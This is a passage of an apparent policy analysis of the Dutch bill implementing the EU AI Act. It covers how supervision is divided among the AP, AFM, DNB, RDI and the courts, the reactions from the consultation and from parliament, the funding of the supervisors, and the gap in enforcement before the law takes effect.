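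These two authorities would have far fewer powers than the others. The bill excludes them from its chapter on enforcement, so they could not impose fines or orders. A person who believes a court has broken the AI Act in its judicial work could ask the procurator general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, unless the complaint concerns the content of a ruling. The procurator general could also bring a case without a complaint. The Supreme Court would then investigate and decide, with written reasons, whether the court had broken the Act.

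This protects judges from outside interference, but it leaves the supervisors close to the bodies they supervise. The chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division would supervise the division's own AI, and the procurator general would supervise the AI of their own office. The Supreme Court would judge complaints about itself. The AP would have been further removed, but it would have had a different conflict because it regularly appears before the courts as a party.

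### A separate AI supervisor inside the AP

The bill would also require the AP to put one board member, who cannot be the chair, in charge of its work under the AI Act. A decision in that field would count only if this member had voted for it. The AP would also have to separate its AI Act staff from those who carry out its other tasks, except for support services. Its advisory council would advise on trustworthy AI and on support for innovation.

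The cabinet wanted a division between AI supervision and privacy supervision, with the two on an equal footing. The final advice had not proposed this, and the second had dealt only with the AP's double role as market surveillance and fundamental rights authority. Aerdts gave no reason for the division in the letter. The employers' organisations had wanted to take the algorithm department out of the AP altogether. The division goes part of the way towards that, but nothing in the letter or the bill shows that they persuaded the cabinet.

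The new board member could block a decision but not force one through. If the rest of the board wanted to ban a system because of its effects on privacy, the member could stop the AP from using the AI Act to do so. The AP could still act under the GDPR, where the member has no veto.

### One credit-scoring system, two users

Suppose a software company sells a system that predicts whether people will pay their debts. A bank uses it to decide on loans, and an energy supplier uses it to decide which new customers must pay a deposit. The system gives people in certain neighbourhoods unjustifiably low scores. Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use under Annex III, so the bank, the energy supplier and the software company all have duties under the AI Act.

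The AP would be the market surveillance authority for the energy supplier and would also supervise the supplier's use of personal data under the GDPR. The supplier would therefore deal with two separate groups of staff within one organisation, and any decision under the AI Act would need the consent of the responsible board member.

The bank would deal with the AFM or DNB for the AI Act and with the AP for the GDPR. The bill does not make clear which of the two financial supervisors it would be. It names the AFM, DNB and the AP together for credit scoring and leaves the division of companies among them to a ministerial regulation. The NVB, the Dutch banking association, pointed out that the government acknowledges in its explanatory memorandum that the boundaries are not always clear. The AFM (2026) later objected to the proposed division between itself and DNB.

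The software company is the hardest case. Each authority supervises the development, sale and use of AI in its own area, and this system belongs to two areas, so the AP and a financial supervisor could both investigate the same fault. They could exchange findings, and the protocol should lead them to interpret the Act in the same way. But the bill does not specify which of them would take the lead, or what happens if one wants the system withdrawn and the other would accept a repair. The ministerial regulation could prevent this overlap by assigning the company to one of them.

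## Consultation, parliamentary questions and funding, April to December 2026

Economic Affairs voluntarily held a public consultation on the draft bill from 20 April to 1 June 2026 because of the public interest in AI.

The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, welcomed the bill in a statement in the trade publication Security Management. He was pleased that the cabinet had taken a big step and had adopted the joint advice almost in full. He said the bill made AI a matter of fundamental rights and supervision as well as innovation. The AP expected its work to expand significantly.

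Aerdts had told the House that the cabinet had "largely" adopted the advice, a weaker claim than "almost in full". In its statement, the AP did not mention the new board member who could block its decisions under the AI Act, or the powers for the RDI that the advice had proposed but the bill left out. It also quoted nobody from the RDI, which is part of the ministry that wrote the bill and so probably had less freedom than the AP to comment on it.

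### The AFM's objection

The AFM supported much of the bill but objected to how it divided powers between the AFM and the central bank, DNB. The Netherlands splits financial supervision by purpose, an arrangement known as the Twin Peaks model. The AFM supervises how financial firms treat their customers and DNB supervises their financial soundness, so a bank deals with both.

The AFM responded to the consultation on 1 June. Ten days later, it summarised its objection in a letter to Finance Minister Heinen, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), its implementation test of the bill. As the AFM understood the draft, the authority that licenses a firm would supervise its compliance with the rules for high-risk AI, so the AFM would supervise credit scoring at the lenders it licenses and DNB would supervise it at banks. But the AFM alone would supervise transparency and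 the bans on manipulation and exploitation at all these firms, including banks. The two would share supervision of the bans on certain kinds of profiling and crime prediction.

The AFM argued that this did not entirely fit the Twin Peaks model or the aims of the AI Act, and that it hindered effective supervision. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, and the AFM counts consumer protection among them. That matches the AFM's mandate, which puts the interests of the individual first. The AFM therefore wanted the bill to designate both supervisors for the bans and the high-risk rules, each in its own role.

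The letter describes two practical problems with the draft:

- A bank might break a transparency rule or a ban because of a fault in its AI system. The AFM would deal with the breach, but DNB would supervise the system that caused it.
- Some mortgage and consumer lenders have a licence from DNB and others from the AFM. Two supervisors would apply the same rule to similar firms, and they might disagree on whether a system is high-risk or breaks the Act.

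The first problem is a good argument for the AFM's proposal, which would let it examine the system behind a breach. The proposal would help less with the second problem, because the two supervisors would still have to agree on what the Act means, and would then both apply it to the same system at the same bank. The AFM also had an interest in the outcome, because it would gain powers over high-risk AI at the roughly 340 banks, insurers and pension funds that DNB licenses.

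Heinen had asked the AFM whether it could carry out the bill as drafted, and the AFM answered that it could, on certain conditions. One was an additional cooperation agreement with DNB, and probably also with the AP, the RDI and the human rights institute. Another concerned the publication of warnings, measures and fines, which the draft did not allow, although the AFM read Article 99 of the AI Act as leaving room for it. In its experience, publication makes supervision much more effective. The AFM also wanted the stricter confidentiality rules of financial law to apply, and it wanted permission to use what it learned from AI supervision in its other work.

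The AFM had budgeted for four full-time posts until 2028, but now considered that too few. It would have to supervise about 6,600 firms of its own as well as the 340 that DNB licenses, and did not know how many of them used AI that the Act covers. It could not yet estimate the cost of a system for reporting serious incidents. It planned to review its costs in the third quarter of 2027.

### What the banks wanted

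The banks supported supervision by authorities that already knew their sector, and wanted it extended. In its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May, the banking association NVB asked why the AP would supervise AI that banks use for recruitment and personnel management, when the AFM and DNB would supervise their credit scoring. The NVB cited the Article 74 default for financial institutions, but recruitment has no direct connection with their financial services. Its practical argument was stronger, because the requirements for high-risk AI are the same in both cases.

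The NVB also found it unclear whether the AFM would supervise the transparency duties at every financial institution or only for financial services. A bank's chatbot for job applicants, for instance, might fall under either the AFM or the AP.

The AP could deal with a bank in several roles. It is the privacy supervisor, but if it suspected discrimination, it could also act as a fundamental rights authority and ask the AFM or DNB for information. The banks wanted to know which role the AP was acting in each time. They also asked for strict confidentiality when supervisors exchanged information about systems that detect money laundering, because criminals could use the details to avoid detection.

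Banks pay for the AFM and DNB through levies. The NVB preferred sector supervisors but asked whether the benefits of sector supervision would outweigh any increase in costs, a concern that supervision by the AP would not raise in the same way.

### Questions from the House

In June, five parties submitted written questions about Aerdts's letter of 20 April: the social-liberal D66, the liberal VVD, the left-wing PRO, the Christian democratic CDA and the right-wing JA21. *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, 2026) contains only the questions, and the committee's earlier version has a blank where the date of Aerdts's reply should be. The April letter and the draft bill had already answered some of the questions, at least in part.

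The VVD wanted a justification for spreading supervision over ten authorities, saying the letter described the choice but gave no reasons for it. The CDA asked how companies and citizens would know which supervisor to approach. PRO asked how the cabinet would prevent supervisors from hesitating to act where their areas met.

Aerdts had given a reason in the letter to the Tweede Kamer, which was that organisations would keep dealing with supervisors they already knew. Where there was no such supervisor, the AP would take on the work, to avoid further fragmentation. Anyone with questions could go to the RDI as the single point of contact. The letter did not compare the costs of ten authorities with those of fewer, so the VVD had a point. But the AI Act's defaults already pointed to seven of the ten, the five product inspectorates and the two financial supervisors.

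JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, who would settle disputes, and which supervisor would take the lead when their powers overlapped. D66 asked whether the two supervisors could draw up joint guidelines, enforcement policies and agendas.

D66's suggestions could build on the cooperation protocol in the draft bill, but the protocol does little to address JA21's concern, because neither coordinator could overrule another supervisor or settle a dispute.

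The CDA asked whether the AP could handle so many new tasks on top of its existing ones, and how its separate AI branch would work in practice. PRO trusted the AP to do the work well, but expected that without enough money it would have to choose between its tasks. The party asked the cabinet to promise this would not happen. D66 and JA21 asked about technical expertise, and JA21 noted that AI specialists were scarce.

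Aerdts made no such promise in the letter. The new tasks might require extra money, Aerdts wrote, or the cabinet might consider setting new priorities within existing budgets. PRO feared the second option because it would mean less money for something else.

**Late entry into force.** PRO complained that the cabinet repeatedly implemented digital laws too late. PRO and the VVD asked about the risk of action by the European Commission, and the VVD also asked whether other member states were late. The CDA wanted legal certainty for companies and citizens in the meantime, and JA21 asked exactly which powers supervisors would have.

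PRO used the ban on indiscriminately scraping photographs of faces as an example. It said Meta was still scraping them on a large scale and asked who could intervene. This was not a clear example, because the newspaper report PRO cited was about Meta using its users' photos and posts for AI, whereas the ban concerns facial recognition databases. The question was still a good one, since no Dutch authority could yet enforce the ban under the AI Act itself.

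Only PRO asked where the cabinet had departed from the supervisors' advice, why, and whether the supervisors could accept the result. Wolfsen's statement had answered the last question for the AP. Aerdts's letter explained why the courts would have their own supervisors but did not list or explain the other departures.

**The sandbox.** The VVD doubted that one sandbox could serve companies working on land, on water, in the air and online. It asked why the cabinet did not want several and whether the whole country could become a sandbox. It also asked whether the first would be ready by August 2026, the Act's deadline at the time. D66 was concerned about access for start-ups and research institutions with little legal expertise. JA21 asked how the supervisors would prevent experiments from harming people's rights or safety.

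The authorities could not suspend any rules in the sandbox, so turning the whole country into one would not free Dutch companies from the AI Act. This also partly answers JA21, because companies would still have to follow the rules that protect people. D66's concern remained, because each authority could turn companies away once it had reached its own limit.

PRO also worried that the European Commission's supervision of the largest AI models would be vulnerable to lobbying and political pressure, since AI rules had come up in negotiations with the United States.

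### Who would pay

The cabinet had made full funding a condition for submitting the bill to the House. PRO asked whether that meant the supervisors would get everything they needed. It might not, because the cabinet could also meet the condition by moving money from other work.

The national budget of September 2026 gave the AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026), in the trade publication Computable, reported that the €56.8 million was €3.8 million more than the previous year's budget had planned for 2027. But larger cuts would follow from 2028, and the AP's budget would fall to €49.4 million in 2030. The AP said it needed €100 million. It already had difficulty handling privacy complaints on time.

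Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumers' association Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible when data breaches were increasing and AI was on the rise. Geert Potjewijd had succeeded Wolfsen as chair of the AP. Digital rights groups such as Bits of Freedom objected that he had defended companies including Meta and TikTok as a lawyer, though others saw this experience as an advantage. Under the draft bill, the chair could not be the board member responsible for the AI Act.

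The AP's total budget does not show how much it can spend on the AI Act, so the cuts do not necessarily mean less money for AI supervision. Monterie described AI supervision as a heavy additional task, but did not say whether the €56.8 million included money for it. Some of the earlier funding for this work came from the AP algorithm department's own budget and from Economic Affairs, which paid for some of the preparation in 2024.

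Long-term funding, however, was not secure. On 17 November, during the House's debate on the 2027 Economic Affairs budget, El Boujdaini (D66), Zwinkels (CDA) and Kathmann (PRO) proposed a motion on the subject. El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) wrote in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* that the government had not yet reserved any money for 2028 onwards to equip the authorities for supervision and for monitoring the effects of AI on fundamental rights. They based the motion's request on the funding duty in Article 70 of the AI Act.

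The members asked the government to establish what supervision required and to inform the House before the spring revision of the 2027 budget, but did not ask for a specific amount. Aerdts had written in April that the intended authorities were already working out the costs, so the House was evidently still waiting for the result seven months later.

The AFM was better placed than the AP to fund its new work. It expected to pay for its extra staff from its existing budget, which the financial sector helps to fund, and could discuss any shortfall with the Ministry of Finance. The AP depends on the national budget, and the draft gives it much more of the new work.

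### What the supervisors can enforce in the meantime

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave the Netherlands more time to set up supervision for high-risk AI, but not for the rules that already apply.

| Rules | Apply from | Intended Dutch supervisor | Enforcement before the implementing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | AP, with exceptions in the financial sector | Only under other laws, such as the GDPR |
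| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Probably the AP, which the draft names for nearly all bans | Only under other laws |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | AP, with exceptions in the financial sector | Only under other laws |
| High-risk AI in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | AP for most fields, RDI for part of critical infrastructure | These rules do not apply yet |
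| High-risk AI in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | RDI for radio equipment, other inspectorates for other products | These rules do not apply yet, but existing product law does |

The gap therefore affects the AP much more than the RDI. Almost none of the AI Act rules that the RDI would enforce apply yet, while the AP is waiting for powers to enforce bans and transparency duties that companies and public bodies must already follow.

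When the European Commission began enforcing rules on 2 August, Dutch authorities still lacked the power to enforce the AI Act. The AFM had stated in its implementation test that it could not supervise even the bans already in force until the law formally designated it. Some reports made enforcement sound further advanced than it was. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026), published by Computable, said that supervisors could inspect and fine companies and public bodies from 2 August.

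A council whose chatbot does not tell residents that they are talking to a machine has been breaking the AI Act since 2 August, but the AP cannot fine it for that. The AP could act under the GDPR if the chatbot also processed personal data unlawfully. The ACM's consumer protection powers would probably not cover a council providing a public service. A resident could go to the civil courts. Once the AP has its powers under the Act, it may be able to act retroactively, as Beljaarts said in 2024 about the bans.

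For now, the AP mainly gives guidance. It has stressed that people must learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it. The AP is also preparing organisations for the high-risk rules. From December 2027, public bodies and companies that provide public services must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and report the results to the supervisor. Monterie (2026, *AP waarschuwt*) reported in Computable that the AP had started a pilot in which organisations could practise with the European reporting template and get feedback. They could register until 21 September. The AP was still only the "intended" supervisor for most high-risk AI.

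### Where the bill stands

Officials at the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering expected to have a revised bill ready around the summer. The last documented step on the bill was the round of consultation and tests, including the AFM's test of 11 June 2026. By early December there was no public record of the Council of Ministers approving a revised text or of the Council of State giving its opinion. The last documented step in the House was the motion of 17 November.

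The cabinet can ask the Council of State for its opinion before arranging the funding, because the condition applies only to submitting the bill to the House. But if the cabinet waits for the spring budget of 2027 to find the money, the two chambers will have only about half a year to pass the bill before the rules for Annex III take effect on 2 December 2027.
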